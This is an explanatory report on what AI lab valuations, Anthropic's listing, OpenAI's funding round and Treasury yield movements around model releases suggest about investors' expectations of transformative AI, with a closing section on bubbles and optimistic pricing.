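Labs usually report annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. The table sets each valuation beside the nearest such figure.

| Company and date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1 billion (December 2024) | 62 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion (August) | 37 |
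| Anthropic, November 2025 | about $350 billion | $9 billion (end of year) | 39 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (listing) | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion (October 31) | 19 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (sought) | $1.4 trillion | about $50 billion | 28 |
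| OpenAI, December 2026 (sought) | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion (November) | 25 |

The September 2025 figures come from Anthropic (2025). The valuation of about $350 billion comes from news reports on a deal in which Microsoft and NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $15 billion. The February 2026 valuation comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026), and the revenue figure comes from GIC, the Singaporean state fund that co-led the round. OpenAI (2026) reported sales of $2 billion a month when it closed its March round.

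Between September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose 5.3-fold while its annualized revenue rose 9.4-fold. If investors had still paid 37 times revenue in May, as they did in September, the valuation would have been about $1.7 trillion. Revenue growth therefore more than explains the rise, and investors paid less for each dollar of revenue in May than in September. The same is true of OpenAI between March and September 2026, when its revenue doubled but the valuation it sought was only 64% higher.

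However, the price already includes the growth that investors expect. If Anthropic had grown as its September investors expected, and they required a return of 20% a year, its value would have risen by about 13% by May. Its value instead rose fivefold, which means that revenue was far above their expectations. Annualized revenue reached $47 billion by May, while even the tenfold yearly growth of Anthropic's early years would have brought it to only about $28 billion.

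Private valuations also stay fixed between deals. February's valuation was $350 billion before the $30 billion of new money, the same as in November, although revenue had grown by more than half since the end of December alone. Three months later the valuation had jumped to $900 billion before new money. A listed share would probably have risen in many smaller steps, and researchers could have matched some of them to particular news.

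Annualized revenue overstates how much a fast-growing company took in over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Business Today. Anthropic also counts the full amount that customers pay for Claude through cloud companies, including the part those companies keep.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of this loss to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors could convert into shares. If a company owes someone shares worth $1 billion and the share price doubles, it records a loss of $1 billion. Most of Anthropic's loss therefore came from investors' growing optimism. Its operating loss, which excludes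 such items, was about $1.3 billion over the same period.

### What $965 billion requires

Rolfes (2026), in a PitchBook report titled *Anthropic*, estimates that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue in 2030 to justify its May valuation. PitchBook sells data and research on private companies, so it benefits from investor interest in them.

The estimate follows from the Gordon formula. Rolfes assumes that investors require 12% a year and that growth slows to 3% in the long run. For investors to earn 12%, Anthropic's $965 billion valuation has to grow to about $1.43 trillion by the start of 2030. The required return exceeds long-run growth by 9 percentage points, so the company must generate 9% of that value in cash in 2030, or about $129 billion. Rolfes's own range is $120 billion to $135 billion. If Anthropic keeps 30% to 35% of its revenue as cash after costs, taxes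 and investment, it needs roughly the revenue he gives.

In June, that meant growth of 62% to 73% a year from a base of $50 billion. By the end of October, annualized revenue had reached $81 billion, so the growth needed had fallen to about 48% to 60% a year. The result is sensitive to growth after 2030. A company still growing by half each year is unlikely to slow to 3% at once, and if long-run growth is 5%, the required revenue falls to between $290 billion and $335 billion.

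Rolfes considered the price somewhat high. He valued Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion in his central scenario and below $300 billion in his pessimistic one. The pessimistic case depends on a low gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. He estimated this margin at 29% for the first quarter by subtracting all of Anthropic's compute spending from its revenue. Most of that spending went to research and training, so serving customers was much more profitable than he had assumed. However, Anthropic would fall behind if it stopped spending on research.

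### Labs with no product

The ratio of valuation to revenue is meaningless for a lab that sells nothing. PitchBook lists Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, at a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in July 2025, months before it released its first product.

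Investors in a lab like Safe Superintelligence are betting on its researchers. If the company will be worth either $1 trillion or nothing in five years, and investors require a 15% annual return, a $32 billion valuation implies a 6% chance of success. If later rounds gave half the company to new investors, today's owners would need a 13% chance of success to earn the same return. Someone could therefore invest while expecting the lab to fail.

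The price is also weak evidence of investors' confidence in scaling. An investor who agrees with Sutskever that ideas are now scarcer than compute might fund his lab and avoid the ones with the largest data centers.

AI's share of the world's venture funding (investment in young private companies) jumped in early 2026 because of a few enormous deals, and there is no clear sign that investors became keener on AI startups in general. The data company Crunchbase put the share at about half in 2025. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Largest Private Round in History*, it reached 81% in early 2026, with 65% of all venture funding going to just four companies. If all four were AI companies, AI received about 46% of the money that went to everyone else, close to its 2025 share. OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised $152 billion in the first quarter, about half of the roughly $300 billion that startups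 raised worldwide. Their total includes $35 billion that Amazon had promised only conditionally.

### Anthropic's listing as a test

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) let a much larger group of investors value a frontier lab. Months before, people had talked of a $2 trillion valuation. As technology shares fell in the autumn, some on Wall Street suggested $1.1 trillion, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Anthropic first proposed a price between $70 and $78 a share. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, and on November 18 the company set the price at $83. Large orders exaggerate demand because investors who expect to get only part of what they order tend to ask for more than they want.

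News reports gave at least four figures for the amount raised, which differ in what they count:

| Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | 980 million shares sold to the public at $83 |
| $93.5 billion | The same, plus 147 million shares that the banks had an option to buy |
| $107.3 billion | The first 980 million shares, plus $26.0 billion of shares sold privately |
| $119.5 billion | All of these |

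Anthropic (2026) reports the last figure as the total after the banks used their option in full. The company received about $117.6 billion before fees, because its co-founders sold almost $2 billion of the shares. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC. All supply labs with chips or cloud services, directly or through others, but they paid the same $83 a share as the public and received non-voting shares.

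Reports of Anthropic's market value are just as inconsistent. At $83 a share, the company was worth $1.1 trillion counting only shares already issued, and about $1.5 trillion including stock options and other shares it had promised, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut*. Post-money valuations normally use the larger count, so May's $965 billion should be compared with the $1.5 trillion figure.

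Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and reached $115.10 that day. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that they closed at $88.91 on the second day, during a steep market-wide fall. They dropped below the offer price on November 24 and fell as low as $73.85 the next day. By December 3 they had reached a record of $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Based on the larger share count, the company's value went from about $2.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion and back up to $2.2 trillion in two weeks.

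Even at its lowest point, and after subtracting the cash from the listing, Anthropic was worth about a quarter more than the valuation investors paid in May, mainly because annualized revenue had grown 72% in about five months. At the offer price, public investors paid 19 times revenue, compared with 21 times in May. If revenue had stayed at $47 billion and the public had still paid 19 times revenue, the company would have been worth about 10% less than in May. The listing therefore gives no sign of the large overstatement that Gornall and Strebulaev found in other companies, but it shows how much the May price relied on rapid growth.

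It is harder to say which public price was right, because the shares fell 36% from their high to their low and then rose by almost two thirds, with no new accounts from Anthropic in between. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026) credits the recovery to favorable analyst ratings, the addition of the shares to a major index, and Anthropic's new research on cryptography. At first, a listed price also has some of the weaknesses of a private one. The offering put only about 8% of Anthropic's shares on the market, and early owners usually have to wait months before they can sell, so the most optimistic investors can still have a large influence on the price.

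### OpenAI's difficult round

OpenAI started raising money again in September 2026, after postponing its listing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported that investors were driving the demand, as annualized revenue had grown 70% since July. Hindustan Times reports that revenue then stopped growing for two months, which people familiar with the matter blamed on a weak response to the GPT-6.2 model. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October.

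By December OpenAI had cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and given investors more time to join, according to Exame (2026). It had secured $11 billion at that valuation in early November, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). The target valuation fell by 11% and the sum sought by a third. When demand for a private company weakens, much of the effect is on the size of the round and the time it takes. A company can also keep its headline valuation up by giving new investors more protection. The valuation alone therefore understates how much investors' opinion has changed.

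Anthropic's listing made OpenAI's price harder to defend. In late November, investors could buy easily traded Anthropic shares for 16 to 19 times the company's annualized revenue, while OpenAI was asking 25 times revenue for shares that are hard to sell. OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that investors also doubted OpenAI's annualized figures and showed irritation at how it had handled the round.

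OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. If it starts 2027 at a yearly pace of $50 billion and grows at a steady rate, that pace would have to nearly quadruple to about $190 billion by December to meet the forecast. OpenAI may manage this, since its revenue had been growing very quickly until September. But the slowdown after GPT-6.2 suggests that a lab's value can depend heavily on how customers respond to one model.

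### What insiders know

Employees see new models months before customers do, and know which experiments have failed. The week news of the $1.4 trillion target came out, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. Staff who had used it could judge how capable it was and how hard the safety problems would be to fix. Most investors had to guess at both, and even a capable model brings in no money from customers if the lab can't release it.

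When one side of a trade knows more about what a share is worth, its willingness to trade is evidence of the share's value. Suppose outsiders think a share is equally likely to be worth $60 or $100, and offer the average of $80. Employees who know the true value will sell only if it is $60, so buyers who get shares at $80 will have overpaid.

Investors offered to buy $6 billion of Anthropic employees' shares at a $350 billion valuation, but the employees sold less than that, according to a Bloomberg headline in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. The valuation later rose to $965 billion, so the shares they kept gained value. In the IPO, the seven co-founders sold less than 2% of their shares. The employees and founders may have kept their shares because unreleased models made them confident, but there are simpler explanations. The employees knew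 that a listing was coming, when they could probably sell more easily and at a higher price, and the founders already had more money than they could spend.

When inside knowledge becomes public, researchers can look for its effect on the share price. On November 30, Anthropic published cryptography results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The shares rose to a record that week, but the rally had begun on November 25. The results may have added to it, but they can't have started it unless word of them had leaked.

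## What bond yields say about expectations of transformative AI

The price of a US government bond depends largely on how much people want money in the future compared with money now. Expecting transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, should change that preference, even for people who own no AI shares. The bond pays the same amount whichever AI company succeeds, so its price doesn't depend on forecasts of any one company's profits.

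A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures. Prices and yields move in opposite directions. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $61.39 at a yield of 5% and $61.98, about 1% more, at a yield of 4.9%. Ordinary US government bonds (Treasuries) pay a fixed number of dollars, so their yields include compensation for expected inflation. The government also sells inflation-linked bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are the most direct market measure of real interest rates.

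### Why a boom and extinction should both raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up long-term real interest rates, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be far richer save less now, and people who expect humanity to die out have no reason to save. In both cases savings become scarce, so borrowers have to offer a higher return.

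With the chance of extinction written separately, their formula is roughly:

r = ρ + d + γg − ½γ²V

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (the extra return people want just for waiting a year), and d is the yearly chance of extinction. Expected yearly growth in consumption is g, and V is the variance of that growth, which measures how uncertain it is. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, a dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

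Uncertainty lowers the interest rate because people save for bad times. Suppose γ is 1 and consumption next year is equally likely to rise or fall by 50%. An extra dollar will be worth 0.67 times as much as today in the good case and twice as much in the bad one, or 1.33 times on average. People therefore want to save, even though expected growth is zero.

Chow and colleagues set γ at 1 and impatience at 1%. With certain growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, their benchmark for transformative AI, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is about 8%. Uncertainty about growth has less effect in this example. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by half a point, or by 2 points if γ is 2.

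The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument online. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the bond market was badly wrong, in which case anyone could profit by betting on higher rates. By March 2026 the rate was 2.75%, Halperin said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he considered it within the normal historical range.

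These rates are strong evidence that investors were not confident of an early boom, but they are consistent with a substantial chance of one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% in ten years, and otherwise it stays at 2%. With the same γ and impatience, the 30-year real rate is only about 3.35%, compared with 3% without that chance. Extra money would be worth almost nothing to people after 20 years of such growth, so the bond's price today comes almost entirely from the 90% chance of no boom. Even a 50% chance of the boom raises the rate only to about 5.3%. By the same calculation, an increase from 1.6% to 2.75% would result if investors went from ruling out such a boom to giving it a 29% chance. Nothing shows that AI caused the increase, and Halperin says that monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explain why rates have risen since the pandemic.

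### Evidence from other countries

Economists had long struggled to find a clear link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues blame the way real rates were measured. Most earlier studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation and subtracted it from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead use inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, and for a larger sample they subtract professional forecasters' inflation predictions from ordinary yields. Their survey data cover 89 countries over about 30 years. They also adjust yields for the risk that a government will default.

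When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast for a country by one percentage point, its real interest rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. If that average held, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 14 points to real rates, but this extrapolates far beyond the ordinary changes in growth used to measure the relationship. In regressions comparing changes in forecasts with changes in real rates, the forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation, so other influences could easily hide the effect of a modest change in expected growth.

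The link with extinction is harder to test because nobody has a record of how likely extinction was in past decades, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not live to see, but they do not measure the effect on interest rates.

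The argument also depends on growth making an extra dollar less useful. If AI leads to new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may remain just as useful to someone much richer. A person who expects a drug in 2040 that adds ten healthy years of life has a good reason to save for it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents this objection and says that better goods in the future could even lower rates. Rates might also stay flat if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbors'. In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise rates.

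### Yields fall around model releases

The formula predicts that yields will rise if investors learn from a new AI model that transformative AI is closer. Andrews and Farboodi's July 2026 paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They found that average Treasury yields instead fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower 30 trading days after the release. Lower yields mean higher bond prices, so summaries that describe this as a fall in bond prices are wrong.

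Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi use two tests to estimate how often an equally large change would appear by chance. In a permutation test, they repeat the measurement 5,000 times, each time replacing the release dates with 30 random trading days and keeping the number in each year the same. This assumes that the timing of releases within a year is random, which would be wrong if labs rush out models in response to one another. A time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and shifting the yield record backward and forward by up to 199 trading days. This test needs a long stretch of data after the last release, so it leaves out models released after July 7, 2025.

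They also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. More than 1,900 participants have predicted when the first general AI system will appear, based on criteria that include a demanding conversation test, robotic abilities and scores on knowledge tests. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13.

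The table shows the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. The figures account for the researchers having tested many bonds at once.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, permutation | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All, time shift | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news, permutation | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Good news, time shift | 3.0% | 12.0% |
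| Bad news, permutation | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Bad news, time shift | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for an effect in the shorter window and after good news, but much weaker for a lasting effect across all releases. Another test compared two rankings of the 30 releases, one by how far the Metaculus date moved and one by how far yields moved. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the rankings was 0.61 in the shorter window (1 would be perfect agreement), so yields tended to fall most when forecasters became most optimistic about the speed of progress. In the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22, which could be due to chance.

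Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release, which is a little puzzling. Some outsiders had early access to new models, but the evaluation group METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release. Rumors may have spread earlier, or something else may have pushed yields down at those times. Trading in Treasuries was not unusually heavy around the releases.

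Other news could also explain the falls in yields. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude model in March 2023, and frightened investors bought safe bonds. This explanation is less likely because dropping any single date from the sample changes the results little, and yields still fall around good news after controls for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of news articles. However, the sample is small, and removing two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant.

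The model releases of 2025 provide a partial check on the original finding, because an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered only 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around good news in 2025, although the estimate for that year alone is imprecise. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, also reports that long-term yields have tended to fall around large model releases, and finds no consistent sign that AI developments have raised them.

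### Turning the fall into a belief

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the formula to ask what investors would have to believe for yields to fall this much. They look at forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for loans starting in the future. If a ten-year bond yields 2% and a twenty-year bond yields 2.5%, an investor who holds the longer bond earns about 3% a year in the second decade.

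Forward rates help separate the terms of the formula. If investors become less certain about long-run growth, distant forward rates should fall more than near ones, because small differences in growth compound over time. Lower expected growth or a lower chance of extinction should reduce all forward rates by about the same amount. After an average release, forward rates beyond ten years fell by about 0.098 percentage points, with no clear difference between near and distant ones. A change in uncertainty about growth therefore seems to explain little of the fall.

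If γ is 2, a fall of 0.098 points in the rate requires expected yearly growth to fall by half as much, or 0.049 points. If growth expectations stayed the same, the yearly chance of either extinction or a world so rich that extra money is useless would have to fall by the full 0.098 points. These two outcomes have the same effect in the model because bonds lose their value to people in both.

Adding up the 30 releases gives a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth or 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. For the yearly chance to fall that far, it must have been at least 2.93% in late 2022, which implies a 59% chance over 30 years. With a 30-year real rate of 1.6%, the other terms in the formula would have had to sum to about minus 1.3%. For expected growth to fall by 1.47 points, investors would have had to conclude from a series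 of better models that the economy would grow much more slowly.

The prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) also count against an explanation based only on extreme outcomes. If only the probability of extinction changed, the ratio of their prices should stay the same, because extinction would make both worthless. Around releases, long-maturity ordinary bonds rose in price relative to TIPS, though the evidence is only marginally significant. This suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation in the distant future.

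### Open-weight models and the opposite reaction

Nearly all the models in the main sample are closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the exercise with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones from labs such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by roughly ten around the median open-weight one, measured from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after it. With all the releases pooled, the effect was close to zero.

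This partly resolves the difficulty with the totals. If open-weight releases raise yields about as much as closed ones lower them, investors' beliefs about growth or extinction may have hardly changed overall. But the two kinds of model use similar technology, so it is hard to see why a closed model would make investors expect less growth and an open-weight model more. The difference may depend on who gains from AI. A closed model's profits go mainly to its developer and its partners, while any company can run an open-weight model, perhaps after borrowing to build its own computer cluster. The study of AI-sensitive shares by Borri and colleagues also found a clear pattern for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

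Björkegren is more confident in the difference between the two groups than in the rise around open-weight releases, which some of his tests could not distinguish from the general trend in yields. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it further away. The two papers use different samples. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to theirs, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical evidence weakened. The evidence linking lower yields to faster AI progress therefore comes mainly from closed models.

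### How good news about AI could lower yields

Economists have proposed at least three ways in which investors could become more optimistic about AI and still buy more government bonds.

Caleb Maresca of New York University argues that the gains from AI may go to owners of risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds lose income. Suppose an owner's yearly income doubles from $100,000 to $200,000 over ten years, while a worker's falls from $60,000 to $50,000. Their combined income grows by about 4.5% a year. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the formula gives a real rate of 5.5% if both incomes grow at that combined rate. If the worker's expectations alone set the real rate, it is about minus 0.8%. In Maresca's full model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).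 The extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

Chow and colleagues had already replied to a simpler version of this argument, arguing that owners who expect to be rich would like to spend some of the money early, so they should borrow from the workers and push the rate up. Maresca's explanation works only if something, such as the risk of losing their investments, makes the owners unwilling to borrow that much. His model also predicts only a small effect on bond yields at every maturity, even if AI spreads very quickly, while the measured falls around releases are large. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that interest rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrived if a household's wealth at that point determined how much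 AI labor it controlled.

In Ricardo Caballero's model of an AI investment boom, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, wealthy households save a larger share of their money. If AI makes them richer, they have more to put into safe assets, and yields fall even if everyone expects to consume more. This implies that shares should gain around the same releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction to good or bad news in the S&P 500 or NVIDIA's shares. The gains could have gone to the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies were private at the time, so nobody could observe daily changes in that wealth.

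*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig and his co-authors Kung and Paron, proposes that faster growth makes the government's debt safer. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy, while spending on programs such as Medicare depends mostly on the number of old people. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower each year for a decade costs the government $572 billion in revenue and saves it only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, which was about $32 trillion, and lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points.

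In an older sample of 17 releases, they report that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days. They estimate that investors would have to expect only about 0.013 points of extra yearly growth to produce that fall, which is much more believable than the changes in beliefs that Andrews and Farboodi calculate. But investors would also have to trust Congress not to give away the extra revenue, as it gave away the surpluses of the late 1990s through the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

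Other prices give this explanation little support. If investors had come to see the US government as a safer borrower, the cost of insuring its debt against default should have fallen, but it hardly changed around releases. Corporate bond yields fell along with Treasury yields after good news. Default insurance does not cover inflation, but a lower risk of inflation is also an unlikely explanation, because yields fell on TIPS too, which already protect investors from inflation.

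The difference between open-weight and closed models seems to depend on who gains from them. Closed models may concentrate profits among wealthy owners, while open-weight models spread them more widely. If safer government debt were the reason, the effect should depend on how much a model adds to growth and tax revenue, and it is unclear why open-weight models would have the opposite effect.

None of the three explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. Another Metaculus forecast, of the chance that human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the supposedly bad ones. Investors may therefore have seen nearly every release as progress. The evidence is thin, because this forecast passed 95% in 2023 and had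 little room to rise after that.

### Why a ten-year yield of 5% is not an AI forecast

The ten-year Treasury yield was about 5.02% on December 4, 2026 (*US-Staatsanleihen*, 2026), and the 30-year yield was 5.403% the day before (More, 2026, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*). Both were high by the standards of the previous two decades, but the formula alone is not enough to conclude that investors had started to expect an AI boom.

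The timing of the rise in yields suggests causes other than expectations of transformative AI. The ten-year yield was below 4% in late February, when the war between the United States and Iran began to disrupt oil supplies. It reached 5.36% on October 7, the highest in regular trading since 2002, according to Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, started raising its interest rate in September to fight inflation. Bloomberg's *Big Banks See Treasury Rebound in 2027 as Fed Concludes Hikes* (2026) reports that traders expected another increase on December 9. Economists surveyed in October also pointed to stronger growth and worries about government debt, according to Financial Express' *US Treasury Yields could stay high for the rest of the decade*. The yield fell to 5.02% on December 4 after news that the economy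 had unexpectedly lost 6,000 jobs in November.

AI affects yields in ways that have little to do with transformative AI. Hyperscalers sell large amounts of bonds to pay for data centers and compete with the government for investors' money. This pushes yields up even if the buyers expect only a profitable cloud business. Investors who sell AI shares in a panic often buy Treasuries, which pushes yields down. During the fall in technology shares in autumn 2026, the ten-year yield dropped from its October peak to about 4.8%, then rose above 5% again after high inflation figures.

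If investors believe that officials will cut interest rates when AI improves, the release of a good model could also lower yields without changing anyone's forecast of growth. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*, describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Federal Reserve governor Stephen Miran and Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve, all argued that AI would raise productivity, reduce inflation and so justify lower rates. Krugman disagrees, and the newsletter The Overshoot notes that the productivity boom of the 1990s may have required higher real rates, because companies wanted to borrow more to invest. Expected rate cuts would affect short-term yields most directly, however, and across all releases the evidence is weakest for one-year bonds.

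If investors expected 30% growth, the effect on yields would probably outweigh all of these influences. But Halperin says that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. By the cross-country estimates, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 3% would add about half a percentage point to the real rate. The ten-year yield rose by more than twice that between February and October 2026, gaining over 1.3 points.

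## Bubbles, borrowed money and other ways prices can mislead

Every method of inferring beliefs about AI from prices assumes that investors pay roughly what they think the future payouts are worth. That assumption fails in a bubble, when prices are higher than a reasonable forecast of profits supports. Anyone who works backward from those prices will infer expectations that reasonable investors do not hold. Prices can also mislead without a bubble, for example when investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell, or when suppliers help pay for their own customers' orders.

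### Why a bubble is hard to recognize

Deciding which forecasts are reasonable is hard. At a discount rate of 10%, a share is worth 20 times next year's payout if payouts grow by 5% a year forever, and 33 times if they grow by 7%. Nobody can show in advance which growth rate is right for a company whose main product is a few years old. The economist Eugene Fama also pointed out that any test of whether a price is too high is partly a test of the discount rate the researcher assumed.

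A later crash doesn't settle whether the earlier price was too high. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of being worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Investors who don't mind risk would pay $300 billion for it, and that would be a fair price despite the 70% chance of losing everything.

In a 2019 paper, Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You examined 40 cases since the 1920s in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled within two years and far outperformed the market. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. But the average return after such a boom was not unusually low, because shares in some of the other industries kept rising. A steep rise was therefore a good warning that a crash might come, but weak evidence that the price was too high.

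### High prices without a bubble

Uncertainty about growth can make a share worth more. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi made this argument in 2003 and later applied it to the technology shares of the late 1990s. At a discount rate of 10%, certain growth of 4% makes a share worth 16.7 times next year's payout. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0% or 8%, the average is still 4%, but the share is worth 10 times the payout in the first case and 50 times in the second, or 30 times on average. If growth then turns out to be zero, the share loses two thirds of its value, which looks like a bubble bursting even though 30 times the payout was a fair price.

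Pástor and Veronesi found that uncertainty about growth could explain the March 2000 prices of the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, only if that uncertainty was high. Uncertainty that high would also have made prices swing roughly as widely as they did, so the explanation passed at least one independent check.

The size of the effect depends on how long growth can stay unusually high or low. If growth is 0% or 8% for only ten years and then 4%, the average value is 17.3 times the payout, just 4% more than if growth were certain to be 4% throughout. Uncertainty justifies a very high price for an AI company only if the company might grow faster than the economy for decades, or if the range of possible growth rates is much wider than in this example.

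Pástor and Veronesi (2009) explain how shares in a new technology can rise and then fall without anyone acting irrationally. At first the technology is small, and investors can limit their risk by owning many other things. Its shares rise as good results come in. If the technology then spreads through the whole economy, its failure would hurt almost every investment at once, so investors demand a higher return for holding its shares. The earlier $100 share had a payout of $4, growth of 5% and a discount rate of 9%. If good news raises the payout to $4.80 but wider adoption raises the discount rate to 11%, the share is worth only $80.

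Investors could not have predicted this boom and fall, because it is visible only in hindsight, in the technologies that succeeded, and they did not know at the start which ones would. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their model in the spread of American railroads before the Civil War and of the internet in the 1990s.

Insurance is another possible reason for a high price. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, argues that investors may value AI shares as protection against losing their livelihoods to AI. In the earlier example, investors paid $77 for a share with an expected value of $65. Judged on expected profits alone, the share was almost a fifth overpriced, but the buyers had made no mistake. Insurance probably explains little of the AI boom, because AI-sensitive shares have earned unusually high returns, and the people with the most to fear from losing their wages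 own few shares.

### Optimists, trends and index funds

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that if pessimists cannot easily bet against a listed share, optimists can set its price, as they do in private funding rounds. Pessimists who bet against a share borrow it from an owner, who charges a fee and may want it back at a bad time, and their possible loss has no upper limit. Many pessimists therefore do nothing, and the price does not reflect their opinion.

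José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong showed in 2003 that a share's price can even exceed what the most optimistic investor thinks the company's future profits are worth. Suppose two groups of investors both value a share at $100 today. By next year, each group will have changed its valuation to $120 or $80, with equal probability and independently of the other. Whoever owns the share can then sell it to the more optimistic group. The price will be $120 unless both groups have become pessimistic, which happens one time in four, so it will average $110. Ignoring interest, investors will pay $110 today for profits that everyone values at $100.

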